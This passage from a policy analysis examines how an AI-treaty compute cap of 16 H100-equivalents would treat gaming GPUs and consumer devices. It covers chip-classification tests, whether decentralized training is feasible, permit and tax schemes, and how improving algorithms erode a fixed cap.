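| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation, 2025) | about 8,000 | 0.51 | 32 | 32 |

If the treaty's technical body followed the American method, 38 RTX 5090s would count as equal to sixteen H100s. They would cost about $193,000 at 2026 prices, well under half the price of the H100s. The choice of method makes no difference to a gamer with one card or a hobbyist with two, but it could matter to a rendering studio or a mining business with fifty.

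TPP avoids most of the odd results that other ways of counting give. The RTX 5090 is faster than an H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which games use heavily, and eleven cards would exceed sixteen H100s. At the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientific simulations need, it would take more than 300 cards. Counting raw operations at each chip's shortest number length would put the figure at 19, because the RTX 5090 can use 4-bit numbers and the H100 can go no shorter than 8-bit.

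These figures should stay current for a while. The RTX 50 series is still Nvidia's newest, and the company was giving the cards away as prizes in August, according to *GeForce at Gamescom 2026* (NVIDIA, 2026). Rumours disagree about when the next series will launch. *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) reported a launch in the first half of 2027, while a leaker quoted in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) expected a longer wait. If the next top card doubled the RTX 5090's TPP, it would take 19 of them to exceed the limit.

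### Tests other than speed

A cap could identify AI chips by some other feature, but the products in the next table are hard to classify by any such feature. The L40S is a data-centre chip with the kind of memory found in gaming cards, and the DGX Spark is a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers.

| Product | TPP | Memory | High-bandwidth memory | Fast links to other units | Sold for data centres |
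|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L40S | 5,860 | 48 GB | No | No | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 8,000 | 96 GB | No | No | In a server version |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | No | No | No |
| RTX 3090 | 2,270 | 24 GB | No | Yes | No |
| DGX Spark | about 2,000 | 128 GB | No | Yes | No |

A threshold based only on **memory size** would cover the wrong machines. The DGX Spark has more memory than an H100 and about an eighth of its speed. Apple's Mac Studio, available in 2025 with up to 512 GB, is slower still. Memory is also easy to increase. The Chinese workshops doubled it on the RTX 4090. Hayton (2026), in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027*, reported that Nvidia would use 3 GB memory modules in its next gaming cards, up from 2 GB in the current ones.

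Memory size works better when combined with speed. A rule for chips with a TPP above 4,800 and more than 64 GB of memory would cover the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 and leave out the RTX 5090, the DGX Spark and the Mac Studio. It would also leave out the L40S, and someone could still assemble a large cluster of 32 GB cards.

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. It is expensive and no current gaming card has it, so a test based on HBM would affect gamers least. A few older cards would fail, such as AMD's Radeon VII from 2019, which is very slow by present standards. The bigger problem is that AI chips can work without HBM. The RTX 5090's ordinary graphics memory is already faster than the HBM in the first A100, at 1,792 GB/s against 1,555 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore counted total memory speed in its January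 2026 rule, regardless of memory type.

**Links between chips** matter for training large models, and Nvidia has left its fast direct connection off gaming cards since the RTX 4090. But the A800 showed that a manufacturer can pass a link test with only a small change to a chip. The DGX Spark would fail such a test despite its low computing speed, because it has a 200-gigabit network port for connecting two units. Links are more useful for assessing a group of machines than a single chip, and the MIRI agreement uses them that way.

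**Marketing** is easy for customs officers to check, since they can read the manufacturer's website, but it lets the manufacturer decide which rules apply. Nvidia also sells the RTX 5090's chip in a server card. The company's software licence forbids most data-centre use of its gaming cards, which supports their status as consumer products, but a buyer can ignore it. A test based on data-centre marketing also misses AI products made for use elsewhere. Nvidia designed the DGX Spark for AI work on a desk, so it would pass that test. Product names are little help, since Nvidia also uses the Spark name for its RTX Spark PCs, which it promotes with Sega games (Mujtaba, 2026, *SEGA's "Legendary" Games Are Coming To NVIDIA RTX Spark*).

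**Price** is the weakest test. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, rose from $1,999 to $5,090 with no change to the chip. The L4, a data-centre card that needs an export licence for China, cost about $2,500 when new. Judged by price, the RTX 5090 would have seemed harmless in early 2025 and more suspicious than the L4 the following year.

### Is there a bright line?

Scher and colleagues seem to give conflicting answers on whether AI chips can be distinguished from other chips. In their notes on definitions, they write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". In their notes on production, they say inspectors could easily tell the two apart, since current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and special components for multiplying matrices.

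The second claim comes from a discussion of factories that also make other products, with smartphone chips as the example. A phone processor is easy to tell apart from an H100. Gaming cards are harder to classify because they have one of the two features but not the other. The RTX 5090 has no HBM, but it does have matrix-multiplying components, as does every Nvidia RTX gaming card since 2018. All of these cards are exempt if a chip needs both features to count as an AI chip. If either feature is enough, they are all included, along with many laptops and phones that have small AI processors. The draft's list of AI chips mentions NPUs, the usual name for those processors.

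The limit on unmonitored clusters doesn't require classifying each chip. It applies to any group of chips that could train or run AI and is fast enough in total, whatever the cards are labeled. The drafters acknowledge that other features, such as HBM, also matter, but consider them less important than operations per second.

This does not work for production, where inspectors have to decide about one chip at a time, before anyone has put it in a cluster, so the treaty has to define which chips count. If it borrowed the American threshold of 4,800 TPP without the exception for consumer products, inspectors would have to track every RTX 5090 from the factory, and Nvidia might well respond by selling something like the RTX 5090 D everywhere. A definition that required HBM would exempt gaming cards but would also miss the RTX PRO 6000. Inspectors would then have to find those cards after they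 were sold, once someone had put 32 of them together.

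## What the world's consumer devices add up to

A single gaming PC is far too slow to train a frontier model. But people own several billion phones, computers and consoles, and a government drafting a compute cap has to decide whether it can safely ignore all of them. Plan A would not restrict them at today's level of production.

### Counting the devices

Sales figures for consumer devices rarely include computing power, so any world total depends on assumptions. The table multiplies a round number of devices in use by a rough average speed for each kind of device. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, on the same basis as the figure of 0.21 H100-equivalents for an RTX 5090.

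| Devices | Assumed number in use | Assumed average speed, TFLOP/s | Total, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5 billion | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| PCs without a separate graphics card | 1.2 billion | 2 | 2.4 |
| PCs with a graphics card | 250 million | 25 | 6.3 |
| Current consoles | 120 million | 20 | 2.4 |
| All | 6.6 billion | | about 19 |

The average speeds are the weakest part of this estimate. Halving them would give a total of about 9 million, and doubling them would give about 37 million. PCs with graphics cards make up less than 4 percent of the devices but provide a third of the computing power, and they are the devices best suited to AI.

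The economist DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, guesses that all the world's computers together can perform 10¹⁰ trillion operations per second, mostly in people's pockets and on their desks. That would be about 5 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's 8-bit unit. DeLong's guess for data centres and other heavily used systems comes to only 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is much too low. About 16 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and companies had sold about 20 million. DeLong's guess for consumer devices may also be too low, but it suggests that 19 million is more likely to be too high than too low.

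On paper, then, consumer devices had roughly as much computing power at the end of 2025 as all the world's AI chips. They have since fallen behind. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) gives a slower rate, a doubling every nine months, at which the total would reach about 50 million.

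Ownership of AI computing power is also far more concentrated. Five companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, while consumer devices have billions of owners. In their summary of a podcast episode on Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 percent of "AI-relevant" computing power is in large data centres that governments could make owners declare. That figure can only be right if "AI-relevant" excludes phones and gaming PCs.

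### How many devices one training run would take

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Based on the table's figures, that is 330 to 660 million devices. Alexander finds it barely imaginable that the Chinese government could enlist that many, and thinks it certainly couldn't do so in secret.

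Alexander gives the estimate without a derivation, but the table allows a rough check. Finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest in 2025, within 100 days takes 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. All the devices in the table have a combined top speed of 1.85 × 10²² FLOP per second, and a good data centre might achieve 40 percent of its top speed in training. If home devices did as well, the share needed would be

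5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 1.85 × 10²²) = 0.8 percent.

Home devices would do much worse than that. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs is growing about fivefold a year, so the next table includes a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP as a guess for late 2026.

| Share of top speed achieved | Devices needed, 2025 run | Devices needed, late-2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, as in a data centre | 0.8% | 4% |
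| 20 percent | 1.6% | 8% |
| 4 percent | 8% | 39% |

Plan A's range fits the 2025 run if linked home devices are about a tenth as efficient as a data centre, or the larger run if they are about half as efficient, which is a very generous assumption.

### Why linked devices do so much less

Memory is the most basic difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1,340 GB at 16 bits each. A phone with 8 GB could hold less than one percent of them even if it stored nothing else. Training takes extra memory, so hundreds of phones would have to share one copy of the model and exchange results at every step.

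**Home internet connections** make that exchange extremely slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed. In the simplest way of dividing the work, every computer has a full copy of the model and exchanges corrections with the others after each batch of data. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 batches, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years.

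Researchers have found that they can greatly reduce this traffic by letting computers work alone for longer between exchanges, up to 500 batches in one experiment, and by having them send shorter, less precise corrections. But a model learns less from the same amount of arithmetic when more computers work separately. Going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 groups and estimates that training would need six times as many FLOP. If the trend continued to 330 million separate devices, training would need about 46 times as many, and even the 2025 run would need more than a third of the world's devices. Nobody has tested anything near that scale, but the trend suggests that Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is too low, and therefore cautious.

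**Unreliable machines** waste more time. People close their laptops, start games and take their phones out of range, and a slow device can hold up the faster ones. Phones running at full speed would soon overheat or run out of battery. DeLong adds that security systems make many computers unusable for a shared project. Some participants might also send false results. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can solve the problems of unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, and is more concerned about whether anyone could gather enough hardware.

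### The largest runs over the internet

Several companies have trained models on computers in different places, connected by the ordinary internet. At the end of 2025 the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier models had used. One of these runs produced Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. Another company, Pluralis, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers' computers. The largest active network that Epoch AI found performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading AI data centre.

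Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest would reach roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, narrowing the gap from 1,000-fold to 250-fold. In July 2026, however, Astral Codex Ten still put the largest successful run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale and noted that it had used dedicated AI chips in different places.

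Two older networks give an idea of how far the growth could go. Folding@home, the protein-simulation project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to training GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money could pay for a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the internet networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't reach frontier scale this decade.

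Folding@home is the better comparison for home devices, since its volunteers used computers they already had. At its peak it had about 0.013 percent of the computing power in the table, so reaching Plan A's 5 to 10 percent would take a project roughly 400 to 800 times larger. Bitcoin grew by paying its miners, but home computers would earn little from AI training. One reader of Astral Codex Ten found that renting out an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, would make a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost.

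The case for ignoring consumer devices is weaker under a lower cap, such as the MIRI agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the largest runs of 2025. If Plan A's estimate refers to those largest runs, 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's devices could exceed the MIRI limit, and Folding@home was about that big. The agreement's joint-workload test would cover such a project but would be hard to enforce. Epoch AI notes that rules that rely on inspecting large data centres cannot work for models small enough to train over the internet.

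### Plan A's rules for AI chips

Plan A's ordinary rules would apply to AI chips and the businesses that handle them. Factories, large customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers, and their chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop them. Companies training AI would publish basic facts, including the size of each training run, and prove that they were running the code they had declared.

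Astral Codex Ten guesses that these rules together would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. None of the rules would require gamers to register anything.

Governments would use chip companies' sales records to find the chips already in use. According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project using the 1.5 percent they might miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post, gives the plan's median estimate for a secret Chinese project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project replied that this figure does not allow for the chance of detection.

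On paper, 5 to 10 percent of the world's consumer devices have a combined speed of roughly 0.9 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The hidden chips could reach a similar speed, but they would be in a few buildings with fast connections, while the devices are spread across hundreds of millions of homes. A government willing to accept the risk from hidden chips has little reason to restrict consumer devices at today's level of production.

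### What happens if production doubles

The plan addresses the risk that an AI-driven boom could multiply the production of consumer hardware. One country or company might then be able to buy as much as 5 to 10 percent of today's consumer devices without attracting attention. If production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments could limit it with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both and let companies make unlimited redesigned chips without permits. Astral Codex Ten also describes a temporary tax that would hold sales at about their 2034 level until redesigned chips were ready. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence.

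A doubling of device speed isn't an obvious danger threshold, because a frontier training run would still require 2.5 to 5 percent of the world's consumer devices, or more than 160 million. The threshold makes more sense if better algorithms also reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

Plan A already includes a permit system for AI chips and robots, which *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes in detail. Countries in the deal could increase their production of computing power and robots no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States would be capped at 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and each robot permit would cost around $200,000. The reviewer thinks even that price is too low and expects this part of the deal to be the hardest to negotiate. Limits based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States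 would object to limits based on what each country already has.

Consumer permits would raise a similar problem, because most phones and laptops are made in Asia but bought all over the world. These permits would also have to be separate from those for data centres, because laptop makers would probably lose if they had to bid against AI companies.

### The price of a laptop

Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 and people would buy 110 million of them a year at that price. The government issues 100 million permits, one for each laptop. Suppose also that people spend the same total amount on laptops whatever the price. The price then has to rise to $1,100 before sales fall to the permitted number:

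110 million × $1,000 ÷ $1,100 = 100 million.

The extra $100 is the price of a permit. Buyers pay it even if the government gives the permits away, because a manufacturer that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it for $100. Free permits would therefore give manufacturers a windfall of $10 billion a year. If the government auctioned the permits, it would collect that money instead.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects to income of this kind and says Plan A creates "state-administered scarcity rents". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that it proposes no central planner and that the public would be able to check the evidence behind any ban on research. Neither point answers his objection about rents. Krier also says the plan's large payments to citizens come from permit revenue. If consumer permits worked the same way, laptop buyers would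 get some of their money back.

A tax of $100 would have the same effect as the permits if the government had predicted demand correctly. But if demand at $1,000 turned out to be 130 million laptops, people would still buy 118 million with the tax, which is 18 million over the limit. With permits, sales would stay at 100 million and the permit price would rise to $300. Permits are better at enforcing a fixed limit, while a tax makes prices easier to predict.

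Redesigned chips would keep the permit price down. If they added $30 to the cost of a laptop and worked just as well for its owner, no manufacturer would pay more than $30 for a permit to use an ordinary chip. Permits could cost much more if the redesign made games or other software slower.

The choice of unit would affect gamers most. A permit for each device would cost the same for a cheap laptop as for a gaming PC, and would encourage companies to make fewer but faster machines, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. A permit for each TFLOP/s would avoid this. At $20 per TFLOP/s, an ordinary new 5 TFLOP/s laptop would still cost $100 more, and permits would add about $400 to the price of a PlayStation 5, $2,000 to a top gaming laptop and $4,190 to an RTX 5090.

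### Is the mid-2030s a realistic date?

Astral Codex Ten expects consumer computing power to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. A doubling between 2026 and 2035 means growth of about 8 percent a year, which looks low. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew by about 28 percent a year, fast enough to double in less than three years. The world's total computing power has grown by about 60 percent a year since the 1970s, according to BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024), although that figure includes data centres and a long period when many people were buying their first computer or phone.

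Most people who want a phone now have one, and annual phone sales have stayed between about 1.1 and 1.5 billion for a decade. Growth in computing power will therefore come mostly from faster devices. If the number sold stayed the same and the average new device became 15 to 25 percent faster each year, the computing power produced annually would double in three to five years, around 2029 to 2031. Doubling would take until the mid-2030s only if progress slowed sharply. High prices could slow it that much, since few people will replace a graphics card that now costs $5,090.

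Demand for AI on home devices could instead increase their total computing power. Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centres* (2025) argues that relying only on data centres to run AI models is unsustainable and recommends moving some of the work to phones, PCs and cars. It claims that this can reduce power use by up to 90 percent. Deloitte doubts that cheap chips in such devices will reduce the need for data centres. Even if Access Partnership is right, the extra hardware would mostly be for running models, and chips designed for that may be poor at training them. A trigger based on total operations per second would still count these chips.

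Alexander's date also assumes that AI does not cause an economic boom, but in the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, US output grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033. If consumer hardware production grew that fast, it would double in about 14 months. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that the boom would at least be easy to notice, because it would show up in ordinary economic data. Another reader expects the sacrifice to be small, with gamers temporarily accepting AI-generated graphics that fall just short of looking like video.

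A third reader, who runs old server hardware at home, would accept restrictions only on machines too powerful to run from a normal household socket, and only if the limit rose as technology improved. A fixed limit at twice today's production would not satisfy this reader. It could also arrive with little warning. A new processor usually takes several years to design, so if governments waited until production was about to double, they would have to rely on permits or a tax until manufacturers had redesigned their chips.

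## Why a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents controls how much arithmetic people can do without supervision, but the results also depend on their algorithms. Here, "algorithms" means the whole training method, including the model's design, the choice of data and how the software divides work among chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers improve it every year, so an unchanged cap allows increasingly capable models.

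### How fast the cap would have to fall

Suppose the computing power needed for some capability falls by a factor of g each year. A cap meant to keep that capability out of reach has to fall at the same rate:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ gᵗ

C(0) is the cap on the day it takes effect, and C(t) is the cap t years later. MIRI takes g to be about 3. A limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. A laboratory server with eight H100s would exceed the falling limit after less than eight months, and a mining rig with eight RTX 5090s after about two years.

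Rearranging the formula gives the time until the limit reaches any particular machine:

t = ln(C(0) ÷ C(t)) ÷ ln g

Sixteen H100s have the same TPP as 37.8 RTX 5090s. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a single RTX 5090 could therefore do what the sixteen-H100 limit allows today after ln 37.8 ÷ ln 3 = 3.3 years. Measured by the 16-bit speed that training normally uses, sixteen H100s equal 75.6 cards, and the time is 3.9 years. The next table adds a slower and a faster rate. Its last column applies the formula to total FLOP, giving the time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what the largest runs of 2025 achieved with 5 × 10²⁶.

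| Yearly gain (g) | Limit reaches one RTX 5090, by TPP | Limit reaches one RTX 5090, by training speed | 10²⁴ FLOP matches the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.0 years | 10.7 years | 15.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If the limit were cut to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, after ten years it would be 0.27 TFLOP/s, which is slower than an average phone.

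The formula assumes that the original cap was only just low enough. If a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap can stay where it is for 4.2 years before it has to start falling. Nobody knows how large this margin is, and at the same rate a two-year wait for the MIRI agreement to take effect would reduce it by a factor of nine.

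The formula also leaves out memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, forty times as much as an RTX 5090, and a method that reduces arithmetic doesn't necessarily reduce memory use. A single card could therefore take longer to catch up than the table indicates.

### How fast algorithms improve

MIRI's figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues analysed models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The requirement therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a likely range of 1.8 to 5.3. The data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so this historical average may not describe progress in 2026.

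MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster, but gives no number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses how AI companies arrive at them. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and the next year's with 3 × 10²⁵. It then estimates how much computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. If the estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient.

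The result depends on the size of the run, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Davidson supposes that it might save 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In the company example, testing the new algorithms at the previous year's scale could reduce the measured gain from 3.3 to 2.5.

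Davidson considers this a small correction for AI companies, which probably compare their algorithms every few months. The correction could be large for owners of private hardware, because their training runs are so small that many methods developed for frontier models might not help much.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency appears at small scale. Earlier estimates implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The paper's experiments on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the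 size of the training run.

A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years is a factor of no more than about 1.5 a year. If that rate applies to home computers, it would take nine to eleven years, rather than three or four, before one gaming card could do what a limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows today. This is good evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it comes from a period when few researchers had reason to optimise for small runs, and a cap would give them a reason.

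### What OpenAI's figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seem to show much faster progress. The data give the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the long first stage of its training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

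This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computing power. In a simplified model where every doubling of computing power or efficiency lowers the loss by the same amount, b, the yearly fall is

b × (log₂ k + log₂ g),

where k is the yearly growth in computing power. A graph of loss against time shows only the total. Suppose OpenAI's computing power had grown fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of 15. Making the loss fall seven times as fast would then take a combined factor of 15⁷, or about 170 million a year, which is absurd.

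A more likely explanation is that the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, the delayed progress arrived all at once around March 2026, when OpenAI combined two years of research in one model and had spare computing power for the models that followed. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

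There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Loss also fails to reflect a lot of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examines 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of 13.3 points among the best open-weight models. An estimate of g based on loss alone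 would leave out this half of the progress.

A limit on loss, unlike a cap on computing power, would not have to follow the falling-cap formula for pretraining, because a more efficient algorithm reaches the same loss with less computing power. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki proposes that laboratories not go below an agreed loss until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. But somebody has to measure the loss and report it honestly. A few large companies could do that under inspection, but nobody could check it on unknown home computers.

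### Running models at home

Home computers can run powerful models long before they can train them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, it needs roughly 65 GB and fits on a 96 GB workstation card, but training it on that card would take more than 300 years at full speed. An RTX 5090 running at half its maximum training speed performs about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, it would be 6.7 years before a year on the card was enough to train a model as good as gpt-oss-120B, assuming memory were no obstacle.

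In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for a single top gaming card to run a model as good as the best in the world. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, again at about four bits each. The average delay depended on the test:

| Test | Average delay, months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 |
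| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 |

For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be longer in ordinary use than on those benchmarks. The result from LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to prepare for, fits that warning. Long answers also take up memory, leaving less for the model. Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of working text, but a reasoning model can average 20,000 in a single answer. Allowing for answers of that length would reduce the largest usable model on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters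 to about 25 billion.

Newer measurements include models far too large for a gaming card. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated the delay in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days. The delay is presumably longer for models that fit on one card.

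Home hardware has also become more useful without becoming much larger. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, so the rise doesn't support the article's description of intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. It still shows how much a private owner can gain from better software alone.

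Companies with data centres train the models that private owners download, so none of these delays measures what people could train at home. An effective cap on training would stop the supply of stronger models and leave people with the ones they already had.

Those models could still help undermine a cap. MIRI thinks that AI systems might be able to do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and that restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people had such systems. Someone whose gaming PC is too slow to train a dangerous model might then use it to find a more efficient way to train one elsewhere.

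### How much computing power new algorithms need

A cap could slow the improvement of algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who later helped write the MIRI agreement, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to work out the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough information.

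Either capping hardware at eight H100s or limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The table compares some of Barnett's examples with the RTX 5090 and with a cap of eight H100s, or about 7,900 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Purpose | Hardware used, TFLOP/s | Equivalent in RTX 5090s | Possible under the cap |
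|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces | 23 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 85 | 0.4 | Yes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable | 149 | 0.7 | Yes |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's memory among chips | 50,000 | 239 | No |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer | 2,540 | 12 | Yes |

The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than half the speed of one RTX 5090. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which an RTX 5090 running at half its training speed could complete in four and a half days. A cap that allows ordinary gaming PCs would therefore not have prevented the invention of the transformer, the most important innovation on the list.

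A cap on total FLOP can miss algorithmic research that a cap on hardware would catch, such as the development of ZeRO. ZeRO changes how chips share their work without changing the result, so its developers could test it without training whole models, but they needed many chips to do so. A quarter of the innovations studied took a negligible number of operations to develop.

The effect on g is hard to calculate from this. The innovations certainly did not all contribute equally, but if they had, removing half would reduce a yearly gain of 3 to the square root of 3, or about 1.7. The limit would then take 6.6 years to reach one RTX 5090 by TPP, twice as long as before. The MIRI agreement's limit is also 16 H100-equivalents rather than eight, so it would have stopped fewer of the innovations.

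Barnett's counts leave out failed attempts and other unpublished experiments, which may have used far more computing power. However, researchers with fewer chips could have used them more efficiently. The study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories.

Future innovations may need more computing power. Among experiments with a significant number of operations, total FLOP grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used across all innovations grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap of 16 H100s would then obstruct far more research than it would have in the past. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Barnett also thinks it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards methods that need little computing power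 to develop and work best in small systems. Such methods would make private hardware more dangerous.

### Could one gaming card be enough?

All these estimates assume that dangerous AI will be a more efficient version of today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, instead expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns roughly as people do. Human brains invented language, science and industry without a library of existing text to imitate. From this he infers that they rely on a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that language models lack.

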